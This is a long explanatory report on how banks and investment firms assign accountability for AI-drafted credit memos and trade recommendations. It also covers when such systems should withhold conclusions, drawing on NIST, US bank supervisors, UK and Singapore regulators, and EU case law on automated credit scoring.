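# Accountability and Abstention in AI-Assisted Lending and Investment Decisions

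## From model output to financial decision: terms and roles

Banks, other lenders and investment firms use artificial intelligence (AI) to score loan applicants, draft the memos that credit committees use to make decisions, and recommend trades. Accountability concerns who builds, checks and approves what such a system produces, and who answers for it when the loan defaults or the shares collapse. Abstention means that a system withholds a conclusion when the evidence is too weak to support one. The two are connected because, if nobody in a firm is responsible for the step at which a draft becomes a conclusion, nobody is responsible for noticing that the evidence is too weak.

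Much of this predates the current technology. US bank supervisors published guidance on the risks of financial models in 2011, and in April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other federal agencies replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence". The order, printed in full in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, keeps the existing statutory definition for now, so "SI" in new federal documents means AI.

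### The chain from data to action

In a hypothetical case, a small business applies for a $250,000 loan. Under its policy, the lender asks for three years of tax returns, but the file holds only the first and third years. An AI system reads the file and drafts a credit memo, the document that presents a borrower's finances and the case for or against the loan. In the draft, the system writes that revenue grew steadily over the three years. Nothing in the file supports "steadily". The middle year may have been ordinary, or the business may have lost its biggest customer and nearly failed.

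Someone first collects data, such as tax returns, bank statements and credit history. The system turns the data into model output, which is whatever it produces before anyone acts on it, such as a score, an estimate or a draft. The output becomes a conclusion when the lender accepts it as established (for instance, that the business earns enough to repay). A decision then commits the lender to lend or to refuse. Only someone with decision authority can make it, either a named person or body with the recognised power to commit the firm, or a delegate acting within stated limits. The final step is action, when the lender sends the funds or the refusal letter.

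Five different parties can easily handle these steps. A loan officer gathers the returns, a software company builds the system, an analyst signs the memo, a credit officer approves the loan and a payments clerk releases the funds. Banks divide the work partly to protect against fraud and error. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank supervisors, expects banks to separate the functions of committing the bank, paying out its funds and accounting for them, according to the text reproduced in Better Regulation's *Principle 26*. The committee's *Principles for the Management of Credit Risk* (2025) also treats granting credit, administering it and controlling the risk as separate areas.

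Model risk is a further reason. The Federal Reserve defines it as the potential for adverse financial consequences from models, including from decisions based on their output, and notes that even a sound and accurate model can carry high risk if people misuse it. A drafting system that performs well on complete files may be a good product, but its developer is not present when an analyst runs it on a file with a year missing.

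In practice, the steps from model output to financial decision tend to merge. Legal 500's *What AI Underwriting Means for Corporate Lenders* (2026), an article by practising lawyers, describes a hypothetical bank that buys a tool to transfer figures from borrowers' accounts into a standard format. The tool starts to flag loans that are close to breaching their terms, then drafts memo language, and eventually the bank's risk ratings change with its output. The tool is now part of the credit decision, although nobody decided that it should be, and the bank's credit policy and list of approved models do not reflect the change. The distinction between output and decision needs defending because a firm can lose it gradually in this way.

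The same chain applies at an investment firm. Suppose an AI system drafts a memo recommending the purchase of a company's shares, using figures from the company's annual report. The company has since filed a newer report that shows far more debt. Every figure in the memo matches its source, but the source is out of date. This problem is harder to catch than the one in the loan file, where a clerk with a checklist could find the missing document. Nothing is missing from the memo, so a check that only counted documents would let the share purchase through.

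### Five roles

At least five roles matter in assigning responsibility for AI, though people who discuss it often speak of "the human" as if there were only one. The table shows these roles in the two examples.

| Role | What the person does | In the loan case | In the share purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Builds the system and chooses its data, assumptions and tests | The software company's engineers | The firm's own data team |
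| Validator | Tests, independently of the developer, whether the system is fit for its stated use | The lender's model-risk staff | The firm's model-risk staff |
| Reviewer | Compares one particular output with its evidence | The analyst who should notice the missing return | The analyst who should check the date of the filing |
| Approver | Uses decision authority to commit the firm | The credit officer | The investment committee |
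| Person who relies on the result | Acts on it without redoing the work | The payments clerk, or another bank that later buys part of the loan | The trader who places the order |

The validator and the reviewer are the easiest roles to confuse. A validator examines the system, usually before its first use and then at intervals, and may never see the $250,000 application, while the reviewer examines that application and may know nothing about how the system works. A lender can therefore have an excellent validation report and still approve a memo that misdescribes a borrower, because good average performance does not show that a particular memo is accurate.

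The Federal Reserve uses the term "effective challenge" for critical analysis by people who have the expertise to criticise a model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get changes made. An organisation chart won't show whether a validator has that standing. If a junior analyst finds a serious fault and the head of lending ignores it, the challenge has not been effective. The Federal Reserve's guidance also lets a bank use a model before validation is complete, for example when there is an urgent business need, provided that the bank pays closer attention to the model's limits and considers controls such as restrictions on use.

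When a lender buys a system from a vendor, the developer's role becomes more complicated, but the lender still has its own role. Even if the vendor keeps its code, data or methods secret, the Federal Reserve regards validation of the product, by the bank or an outside party, as an important part of managing the risk.

Reviewers can also examine decisions after they are made. Credit risk guidance hosted by Better Regulation, which appears to predate the Basel Committee's 2025 revision, describes credit reviewers who are independent of the business and report to the board, an audit committee or senior managers without lending authority. Reporting to managers without lending authority matters because a manager who approved the loans has a reason to dismiss findings that they were bad.

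Investment firms traditionally divide roles in a similar way. Portfolio managers propose trades, risk teams challenge the exposures, investment committees approve allocations and compliance staff review activity afterwards, according to *When AI Trades, Who Is Responsible?* (2026), an opinion post on the blog of CFA Institute, the professional body for investment analysts.

One person may hold several of these roles, especially at a small lender. Having the same person review and approve a modest loan is workable. Having the same person develop and validate a model is much less so, because the validator's job is to find faults in the developer's work.

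### Three lines of defence

Banks also group their staff by distance from the business that earns the money. In the Basel Committee's *Corporate governance* (2026), the first line of defence is the business, which owns and must manage the risks it takes. The second line consists of the risk management function, which identifies, measures and monitors risk independently of the business, and the compliance function, which deals with legal risk. The third line is internal audit, which assures the board that the whole arrangement works and that staff apply the policies consistently.

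The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, dropped the word "defence" from the name of its model in 2020 and published a new version in July 2026, presented in its *Statements of Position*. Protecht's *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026), a commentary from a risk-software company, finds the core structure unchanged and summarizes it as a first line that makes decisions, a second that improves them, and a third that provides assurance over how the firm makes them.

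In the loan case, the analyst and the credit officer would normally sit in the first line and the validator in the second. The Federal Reserve describes internal audit's usual task as judging whether the bank's model-risk practices are rigorous and whether staff carry out the policies. An auditor would therefore check whether anyone had validated the drafting system for incomplete files, but would not rebuild or retest it. The board sits above all three lines and, according to the Basel Committee, may delegate functions to its committees but keeps the responsibility.

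The three lines concern independence, not who was responsible for a particular loan. A bank where all three work properly may still be unable to name the person who accepted the word "steadily".

### Predictive, generative and agentic systems

"AI" covers tools that produce quite different things. A predictive system produces a number or a category, such as the probability that a borrower will default. It goes wrong when the patterns it learned stop holding (called drift), when it treats some groups of applicants unfairly, or when nobody can explain why a score came out as it did. Missing data is a less visible problem. Many scoring models need a value in every field, so the software may fill a gap with an average and produce a score that looks like any other. A lender can eventually compare the predictions with what borrowers did, which is a great advantage for a validator.

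A generative system produces text or other content. Legal 500 lists two particular dangers of such systems: hallucination, meaning statements without a basis in the source material, and uncertainty about where a statement came from. Of the two running examples, the small-business memo shows the first danger, because it contains a claim that no document supports. The equity memo shows the second. It contains nothing invented, and its fault lies entirely in the source.

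An agentic system takes actions through other software, with limited human involvement. In the loan case, it might helpfully email the applicant to ask for the missing return. With wider permissions, it might also send the refusal. The dangers concern the system's authority, including what it may access, when it has to stop, and whether it must record what it did. The CFA Institute post argues that agentic trading moves the real decision from the individual trade to the design of the system, since the people who set the limits have already decided what it may do unattended. That seems right, but it makes approval harder. A committee that approves the limits is approving trades it hasn't seen, and unless one limit covers the age of a company's filings, the committee has in effect agreed to let the system buy shares based on outdated filings.

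Legal 500 notes that a single vendor platform may do all three jobs. The Federal Reserve left generative and agentic AI out of its 2026 guidance, saying they are new and changing fast, and expects banks to govern them through their wider risk management. The guidance may therefore cover a score from such a platform but not the memo built around it.

### Abstention, refusal and referral

Suppose the system gives no assessment of whether the business can repay, and reports the missing return as the reason. The system has abstained, and has made no finding for or against the borrower.

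Suppose instead that the model drafts a memo against the loan because earnings in the two years on file would not cover the repayments. This is a recommendation to refuse, which is a conclusion about the borrower. The credit officer can accept the recommendation or override it by deciding differently.

A refusal happens when a person with decision authority turns the loan down, so neither event is a refusal. US credit law ordinarily treats a refusal as an "adverse action", a category that also includes certain unfavorable changes to credit terms. According to Legal 500, the rules cover business borrowers, and when the law requires a statement of reasons, the lender must give the specific principal reasons.

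The officer can also keep the application open and ask for the missing return. The case is then waiting for evidence, and nobody has decided it yet.

When a system abstains, the case should go to a person or another process. This is called referral (deferral in the technical literature), and a firm has to build it as a separate step. If the system abstains without referring the case, the application sits in a queue, possibly with no one responsible for it.

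A firm could easily confuse these events. If the software offers only "approve" and "decline", an abstention has to go under one of them, and a cautious designer will choose "decline". A missing document then counts against the borrower, and the refusal letter may give the wrong reasons. Waiting can also turn into refusal, since an applicant who hears nothing for three months has no loan and no letter explaining why. The confusion is harder to detect with the equity memo, because the visible result of all four events is that the firm doesn't buy the shares. Unless the firm records the events separately, it cannot tell later whether the system rated the company a poor investment or never had the evidence to rate it.

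The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes something close to abstention, without using the word, in its *AI RMF Core* (2023), part of a voluntary framework for managing AI risk. It calls for systems that "fail safely", particularly beyond their knowledge limits. The framework has four functions. Govern means setting policies, responsibilities and a culture of risk management across the organisation. Map means establishing what a system is for, where people will use it and whom it could harm. Measure means testing and monitoring the system for those risks. Manage means deciding what to do about them, up to switching the system off.

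### Two claims to test

Naming a human approver secures accountability only if it gets somebody to look at the evidence, with the time to do so and the power to say no. Otherwise it mostly settles whom to blame. A signature is weak evidence of review, because a credit officer can sign the memo without opening the tax returns, and then her name is on a loan she hasn't judged. Executives at firms that sell these systems often cite the named approver as a source of accountability. "A named human still signs it off," James Mackonochie of the regulatory-software company CUBE, who has a commercial interest in the claim, tells FinTech Global in *AI is moving closer to the risk decision*.

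The other claim is that a gate reduces harmful errors with tolerable drawbacks. A gate is a check that an output must pass before the firm releases it as a conclusion or acts on it. An example from Aurimas Bakas of the technology company COPLA shows why one is needed. He told FinTech Global that a model working from an incomplete list of suppliers gives confident output about a partial picture, which is the same fault the loan memo had. But a gate that demands every document will also delay sound businesses while staff collect paperwork, sometimes when the two returns on file would have been enough. Withholding a conclusion that the evidence supported is a false abstention. To test the claim, a firm would have to count the false abstentions, the bad memos that the gate caught, and the bad memos that passed, like the one on the shares.

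## What the NIST framework and bank supervisors' documents ask for

A lender that wants its drafting system to stop when a tax return is missing could look for instructions in NIST's framework, in US supervisors' guidance on financial models, or in a document that one of those supervisors wrote for its own examiners in November 2026. None of them binds the lender, but banks tend to build their policies from documents like these.

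### Roles and knowledge limits in the NIST framework

NIST divides each of the framework's four functions into categories and subcategories, and each subcategory describes an outcome that an organisation should be able to demonstrate. NIST cautions that the actions are not a checklist and need not be taken in a fixed order. Ten subcategories concern who is accountable for a system or when it should stop.

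The NIST framework covers responsibility mostly under its Govern function. Under Govern 2.1, an organisation documents people's roles and lines of communication for AI risk and makes sure staff understand them. Under Govern 2.3, executives take responsibility for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying AI. Govern 3.2 is the most relevant to the credit memo because it covers policies that define and separate roles in "human-AI configurations", where people and AI systems share a task. A lender could meet it by writing down that the analyst compares the memo with the tax returns, the credit officer decides on the loan, and the officer may not treat the system's draft as the analyst's check.

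NIST's *Govern*, part of a companion Playbook of suggested actions, gives more practical advice. It suggests putting contact details on work documents so that people feel responsible for them, keeping an inventory of AI systems that a specific person or team manages, and setting up "appeal and override" processes through which people can rule on a system's output. The Playbook also describes a common way of scoring risk by multiplying impact by likelihood. This helps rank systems, but it can hide differences that matter to a lender. On five-point scales, a tool that often misdescribes small loans (likelihood 4, impact 2) scores 8, and so does a tool that seldom misdescribes very large ones (likelihood 2, impact 4). The first tool needs an automatic gate, while the second probably needs a better reviewer.

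Under Map 2.2 of the NIST framework, an organisation documents the system's knowledge limits and how people will use and oversee its output, in enough detail to help whoever has to act on that output. Under Map 3.5, it defines, assesses and documents its human oversight processes. In the loan case, a useful statement of limits would be that the system can describe a trend only when the file holds all three years of returns. The equity memo needs a statement that the system reads the annual report it receives and does not look for newer filings.

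The Measure function covers testing. Measure 1.3 calls for independent assessors, or internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system. This is a weaker condition than the Federal Reserve's effective challenge, because a colleague from another team would satisfy it even if nobody had to listen to her. Under Measure 2.5, the organisation shows that the system is valid and reliable, and documents how far the results hold outside the conditions in which it was developed. Measure 2.6 requires that the system fail safely beyond its knowledge limits and that the remaining risk stay within the organisation's stated tolerance.

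Under Manage 1.1 of the NIST framework, an organization determines whether an AI system achieves its purpose and whether development or deployment should go ahead. Under Manage 2.4, it sets up ways to override, disengage or switch off a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use, and assigns responsibility for doing so.

Almost all of this concerns the system rather than particular outputs, so a lender could meet all ten and still have no rule for a file with a missing year. "Fail safely" is also ambiguous. In a lending system, it could mean abstaining and referring the case to an analyst, or recommending refusal, which also protects the bank's money. NIST leaves the choice to the organisation, so someone at the lender has to make it explicitly.

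The table is an example of how a lender could apply the four functions to the $250,000 application. A small lender would combine some of the jobs.

| Function | Who acts | What record is left | What would stop the memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | The executive responsible for lending | A policy that names the reviewer and approver and states their powers | The memo has no named reviewer, so it can't go to the credit officer |
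| Map | The manager who owns the tool, with its developer | A statement that the tool can describe trends only from three years of returns | A check at intake finds two returns and marks the file as outside the tool's limits |
| Measure | The validator | Results of tests on deliberately incomplete files | The tests show that the tool invents trends across gaps, so the validator restricts it to complete files |
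| Manage | The credit officer for this memo, and the executive for the tool | A log of each hold, the reason for it and who lifted it | The officer sends the memo back, and the executive suspends the tool if the fault recurs |

Only the intake check under Map would reliably act on this file before anyone read the memo. The Measure row works only if a validator thought of incomplete files, and the Manage row works only if an officer notices one word. A similar check for the equity memo would have to search for later filings, which is more work than counting returns.

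NIST is revising the 2023 framework and plans to update the Playbook afterwards. The US Treasury has also backed a 2026 version of the framework for financial firms. The Playbook still cites the 2011 guidance on model risk and an examiners' handbook on the same subject, although supervisors withdrew both in April 2026.

### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

The Federal Reserve issued the 2011 guidance as Supervision and Regulation Letter 11-7 (SR 11-7). It wrote the guidance with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which charters and supervises national banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the third federal bank supervisor, adopted it in 2017. The April 2026 replacement is SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC.

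The 2026 guidance keeps effective challenge, and its criteria for a challenger (expertise, independence and standing) are nearly the same as the incentives, competence and influence the agencies listed in 2011. The revision changed which banks the guidance is for, which systems count as models, and what happens to a bank that ignores it.

According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to organisations with more than $30 billion in total assets. It may also be relevant to a smaller bank that has many complex models or does business outside traditional community banking. A small local bank making $250,000 loans would usually be well below that threshold, but it may be the kind of bank that buys a drafting tool and has no model-risk staff to test it.

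The agencies now define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. A probability of default is such an estimate, but a paragraph about revenue growing steadily is not, so the memo would probably fall outside the guidance even if the agencies had not separately excluded generative and agentic AI. The definition also leaves out deterministic rule-based processes that have no such theory behind them. The simplest check against unsupported conclusions, a rule that withholds the conclusion when a tax return is missing from the loan file, is one of these processes, so the guidance doesn't cover it either.

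That is defensible drafting, because supervisors never intended banks to validate every rule in their software as a model. But a bank that tests only what meets the guidance's definition of a model will test neither of them.

The agencies also state that failing to follow the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism". Supervisory guidance already lacks the force of law, but this promise goes further, because supervisors ordinarily use criticism after an examination to get banks to fix problems without enforcement action. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models at the same time, including an appendix on safety and compliance issues.

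The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that because the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, bankers must sort out many of the concerns themselves, especially for agents. The agencies promised a request for information "in the near future" on model risk in general and banks' use of AI in particular, including generative and agentic systems. It is unclear whether they have issued it.

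### The OCC's framework for examiners

Acting alone, the OCC issued a framework on 4 November 2026 to help its examiners evaluate how banks use AI in ordinary business, including credit decisions. The framework came with Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026), signed by James M. Gallagher, the chief national bank examiner. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to use the framework to assess themselves, and that the OCC says it sets no enforceable standards. The framework applies to national banks, federal savings associations and the federal branches and agencies of foreign banks. It covers a bank's own market activities but not an independent investment firm buying shares.

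The OCC (2026) framework groups sixteen components under six pillars. Purpose defines what actions the system may take. Risk covers the consequences if an output or action is unfit for its purpose. Control covers measures against unauthorised or unsafe actions. Oversight establishes who monitors the system and who is accountable for its use. Resilience covers detecting failures and recovering from them while the bank keeps running. Assurance provides evidence that the controls continue to work.

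Purpose is the useful pillar for abstention. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may document what a system is and is not for, what data it may use, and the circumstances that may require human review or suspension, both before deployment and after a material change. A lender could list the missing tax return among those circumstances. The OCC doesn't suggest such a rule or say what evidence a conclusion needs, and the wording throughout is "may".

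The pillar also applies to a tool that gradually becomes part of the credit decision without anyone deciding it should. Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) quotes the OCC as saying that examiners may treat activity outside the approved purpose as a control failure even when the result "appears reasonable". This rule is sensible because a bank that waited for a bad memo before objecting would discover the change in use only after the tool had influenced many loans.

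#### Risk tiers

The OCC's main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of failure grow, regardless of how advanced the technology is. A crude rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps write internal drafts. Crowell & Moring reproduce four illustrative tiers that follow from this principle.

| Tier | Profile | Examples |
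|---|---|---|
| 1, critical | Acts directly, with little chance of reversal and a high impact on customers or finances, at least partly on its own | Real-time credit decisions, autonomous payments |
| 2, high | Acts directly or weighs heavily in a decision, while a person monitors it | AI-assisted underwriting, messages that an agent sends to customers |
| 3, moderate | Supports a decision that a person must approve, with reversible results and limited sensitive data | Summarising internal documents for credit memos |
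| 4, low | Takes no direct action and sees no customer or financial data | General questions from employees |

The third tier includes credit memos by name, but the small-business memo only partly fits there. Summarising two tax returns is tier 3 work, but the same tool can also judge, in the same paragraph, that revenue grew steadily. In a document that makes the case for a loan, that judgement looks more like assisted underwriting, which is tier 2.

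The scheme is also partly circular. A use belongs in tier 3 partly because a person must approve the output, and the lower tier then justifies lighter controls. If the person approves everything without reading it, the bank has based the tool's classification on a safeguard it doesn't have. The bank therefore needs to test the approval step before relying on it for the classification, and probably again once staff are used to the tool.

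Banks have plenty of discretion because the OCC sets no mandatory scoring formula and attaches no fixed controls to a tier, as Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) points out. Examiners may look at whether an action is reversible, how independently the system works, how sensitive its data is, whether anyone can trace its outputs, and whether it comes from a vendor. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) explains that the OCC connects traceability with lenders' duty to give refused applicants reasons.

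#### The test of a reviewer

The OCC distinguishes a human in the loop, who approves an output before anyone uses it, from a human on the loop, who monitors an autonomous system and can step in. As National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* paraphrases the OCC, either arrangement counts only if the reviewer has the expertise, information, authority and capacity to evaluate, reject, change or stop what the system does.

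Suppose an analyst reviews the loan memo. She has the expertise if she can read a tax return, and the information if she has the returns as well as the draft. She has the authority if she can send the memo back without asking the loan officer, who wants the deal to close. Capacity is the easiest part for banks to get wrong. If she has forty memos to review in an eight-hour day, she has twelve minutes for each. That may not be enough to open the returns and compare the years, so she could approve the memo without checking it properly even if she has the expertise, information and authority.

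The OCC's four-quality test for reviewers is the best part of the framework on accountability, because it turns "a human signs it off" into conditions that someone can check. An examiner can ask, for example, how many memos the analyst handled on a given day. The OCC, as quoted by Crowell & Moring, warns against reducing the reviewer's role to "a nominal click". However, the test doesn't require independence from the system's answer, so a reviewer who has all four qualities may still read the draft first and then look at the returns for confirmation.

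The equity memo is harder to check, even for an analyst with the expertise, authority and time, because she doesn't have the newer filing. The information part of the test therefore has to cover evidence that the system never used. A bank could easily overlook this requirement if it took "information" to mean access to the system's sources.

#### Testing, vendors and enforcement

The OCC recognises that validating a system once may not be enough when similar prompts produce different answers, or when its behaviour changes after an update. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes that changes to prompts and modifications by third parties can also make a single validation inadequate. If a vendor replaces the underlying model in March, a lender that tested the system on incomplete files in February has not tested the new model. National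 Law Review therefore lists contract terms for banks to consider, such as advance notice of material changes, rights to monitor and test the product, and responsibility for errors that harm customers.

In June 2024 Michael Hsu, then acting head of the OCC, complained that responsibility for faulty AI fell mostly on the companies that use it. He proposed sharing it with the providers, much as cloud computing companies share security duties with their customers. ABA Banking Journal's *Hsu* (2024) reports that he also described AI as moving from a source of inputs, to a co-pilot, to an agent, and wanted banks to establish controls and accountability before "opening a gate" to the next phase. These gates apply between stages of adoption, so they would not stop an individual memo, although a bank that had thought carefully before letting a summarising tool draft credit judgements might have built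 a gate that would.

Examiners can formally direct a bank to correct something by issuing a "matter requiring attention". Since 2 November 2026, the OCC and the FDIC have allowed one only for an actual violation of banking or related law, or for an imprudent practice that meets set criteria for material financial risk, as Crowell & Moring explain. Neither a departure from the framework nor a possible future violation is enough. A bank whose analysts approve memos on small-business loans with little review might lose very little money on any of the loans. An examiner could raise the concern, but would probably struggle to turn it into a formal finding until the weak review had broken a law or put significant money at risk.

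### Better Markets' objections

Better Markets, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter financial oversight, criticised the framework in late November. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), a report based on the group's own material, Better Markets argues that the OCC does not address the risk of AI rejecting creditworthy applicants without a clear reason. The group also says that the OCC leaves out the principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for a bank's risks, and that the framework is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk.

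The complaint about reasons seems overstated. The OCC's tiering factors include the ability to explain an output, and they explicitly refer to the notices that refused applicants receive. The OCC also says that using AI does not change a bank's legal obligations. But Better Markets is right that the framework does not require a bank to show that it can explain a refusal. In a separate report, the group asks for independent audits of lending models and a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI. Both would need binding rules, which an examiners' guide could not impose.

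The group has a stronger point about boards. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the board and senior management "may" set an appetite for AI risk, identify accountable executives and owners for each use, and receive information about important systems. These are tasks they might take on. The Basel Committee goes further, saying that boards in general answer for the result whether or not they took on such tasks.

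The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category. The alleged inconsistency concerns only risk appetite, the amount of risk that a board is willing to accept. Banks don't have to define a separate risk appetite for AI, though the governance component says the board may establish one. These statements are consistent because the step is optional. But Phillip Basil of Better Markets argues that the classification matters because it shapes the limits and controls that banks build. The framework gives examiners little help in judging whether it is a problem for a bank to have no limit on AI-drafted memos.

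The OCC says it takes a lighter approach partly because AI adds to or changes risks that banks already manage, such as credit and compliance risk. The best argument for this position, though it is an inference from what the OCC says, is that a separate category for AI risk would divide responsibility for a bad loan between two sets of staff. The OCC also says that the technology changes fast and banks differ, and it intends to update the document regularly. It wants to support reasonable adoption of AI and reduce undue burdens on banks, in line with the September executive order. These reasons support flexible controls, but they are weaker grounds for not specifying who is ultimately responsible, because a statement that the board answers for the bank's AI would not go out of date when the technology changed.

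### Britain and Singapore

Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, in force for banks since 2016, holds individual managers accountable. A firm gives each senior manager a written statement of responsibilities, and regulators approve the appointment. If the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area, regulators can act against the manager personally, but they must show that the manager didn't take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that job. If a lender's AI tool misdescribed hundreds of borrowers in breach of a rule, regulators would know from these statements which manager to question.

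Regulators can also enforce the regime's conduct rules against individuals, including the analyst who missed the gap. These rules, which include acting with due skill, care and diligence, apply to nearly all bank staff except those in ancillary jobs, but one bad loan does not necessarily breach them. The "reasonable steps" test also gives managers a strong reason to keep records. That is mostly good, but a manager who expects to defend herself with a file of policies and validation reports may care more about having the file than about whether anyone follows the policies.

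The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published its model risk principles as SS1/23 in 2023, and they took effect in May 2024. They apply to banks approved to use their own models to calculate regulatory capital, and the authority expects each of these banks to make a senior manager responsible for the whole model-risk framework. SS1/23 differs from SR 26-2 in ways that matter for the memo and the gate. It counts methods with qualitative output as models, and it asks banks to consider applying the relevant controls to complex rule-based methods that materially affect decisions. A British bank would therefore find it harder to argue that a drafting system is outside its model-risk policy, although a simple count of tax returns would probably not qualify as complex.

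The Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises how firms treat their customers, has relied on existing rules such as the senior managers' regime instead of writing a separate rulebook for AI. In January 2026 it launched the Mills Review of AI's long-term effects on retail financial services.

The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights reported in September 2026 that "the mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough for meaningful involvement. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) quotes the committee and describes its condition that a reviewer be informed and independent enough to form a view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. The OCC's test lacks this condition. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act within the time available. A lender could apply the committee's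 condition by having the analyst note the revenue for each year before she opens the draft. She would then see the gap herself before reading a sentence about steady growth that suggests there isn't one.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) has firms match their controls to the scale and risk of their AI use. Its November 2025 consultation draft proposed rating each use by its impact, its complexity and the firm's reliance on it. Asking about reliance is helpful because it draws attention to what people do with the output. A memo that everyone treats as final would rate high on reliance even if the software behind it were simple. MAS also has a runtime framework for agentic finance, which gives more detailed guidance on how firms can authorise and record agents' actions and when to escalate them to a person. Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB describes both in *Human oversight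 in AI should be measured, not assumed*, published in The Business Times.

Pan also cites McKinsey's finding that human oversight made up 70 to 75 per cent of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent, compared with 20 to 25 per cent for the model's processing, which explains why firms will be tempted to cut back review. Pan concludes that firms should concentrate human judgement where it changes the outcome. A technology vendor has an interest in that conclusion, and the figure comes from customer service, which is very different work from reading tax returns. Still, a lender that pays for review of every memo has good reason to find out whether the review catches errors.

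### Assigned duties and performed duties

A lender can use these documents to assign duties quite thoroughly. It can name an executive, a tool owner, a validator and a reviewer, give the tool a risk tier, and write down when the system should stop. An outsider can tell from the resulting policies whether anyone was supposed to check the missing tax return, but not whether anyone did.

In a footnote to its own framework, the OCC discloses that it prepared the document with the assistance of AI and that "a human" reviewed, edited and approved the content. There is no particular reason to doubt this, but the footnote does not name the person or describe the checking, so readers can tell that the agency had a review step but not how good it was. The same would be true of the analyst's signature on the loan memo.

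Other records give better evidence of human review. Crowell & Moring suggests that banks may need approval and intervention records to support their claims of human oversight, and system logs to show whether an agent stayed within its authority. A log could show that the analyst approved the memo forty seconds after opening it and never opened the tax returns, which would be fairly strong evidence of an inadequate review. A log showing that the analyst opened the returns would be weaker evidence of a proper review, because the analyst may not have read them.

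Counting how often reviewers send memos back has a similar weakness. If they return one in five hundred, the system may be very accurate, or the reviewers may have stopped looking. Pan reasonably says that a checkpoint may remain necessary for audit or accountability even when interventions are rare, but the bank still has to know which explanation is true. It could find out by adding test files with known gaps to the analyst's ordinary queue and counting how many of the resulting memos the reviewers send back.

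## What lending and investment law says about who decided

A lender or broker that breaks the law can face a lawsuit, a fine or an order to change its practice, while a bank that departs from supervisory guidance may only receive a comment from an examiner. Lenders often say that their models only make recommendations and that people decide. The European Union's highest court has examined that claim by looking at how lenders actually use the models' scores. US law mostly doesn't require determining whether a person or a machine made the choice, because the lender or broker has the same duties either way.

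### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A firm may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with her, EU or national law authorises it, or she has explicitly consented. A firm that relies on the contract or on consent must let her ask for human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

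SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives lenders scores that predict whether people will repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman, known in the proceedings as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA what information it held on her, it told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores. It kept the factors and their weights secret, and said that its customers made the actual decisions.

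The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected that defence in *Case C‑634/21* (2023) after applying the three conditions in Article 22. First, there must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, and the court read it broadly enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay. Second, the decision must be based solely on automated processing, as SCHUFA's scoring was. Third, it must significantly affect the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan in almost all cases. The CJEU concluded that when a lender draws that strongly on a score, producing the score is itself the automated decision.

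The court also reasoned that if a score were only a preparatory step, the applicant could be left without an explanation of it. The agency would not have to explain its logic to her, since it had made no decision. The bank would have made the decision but could not explain the score, because a bank generally doesn't know how the agency calculated it. This is the most persuasive part of the judgment, since it doesn't depend on how one defines "decision".

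A firm that says its model "only recommends" therefore has to look at what happens after the recommendation. A lender that refuses 98 of every 100 applicants who score below its cut-off is in a position close to that of the banks in SCHUFA, whatever it calls the score in its policy. If its officers examine those applications and lend to 40 of the 100, it has a much better case that people decide. The court set no threshold between these two cases.

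The judgment concerned an outside agency. The argument about the gap in protection is weaker when a lender builds its own model, because it can explain both the model and its lending decisions. But the lender still has to show that its refusals aren't solely automated. Under guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, human involvement counts only if it is more than a token gesture and comes from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, so an officer who confirms every score would not qualify.

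The reasoning in SCHUFA probably also applies to abstention, although the case concerned a score. If a lender refuses nearly everyone on whom its system abstains, the abstention determines the outcome as a low score did in that case. The lender would then be making automated refusals while believing that its system had reached no conclusion.

All of this protects individuals. A sole trader who applies for the $250,000 loan could rely on Article 22, but a company could not.

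### Explaining the logic

An Austrian phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because the credit-assessment company Dun & Bradstreet had automatically rated her as a poor risk. The information the company later sent her suggested that her credit was very good. The company also told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", which did not explain the refusal. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought she should receive the mathematical formula, the value she scored on each factor and the intervals behind those values.

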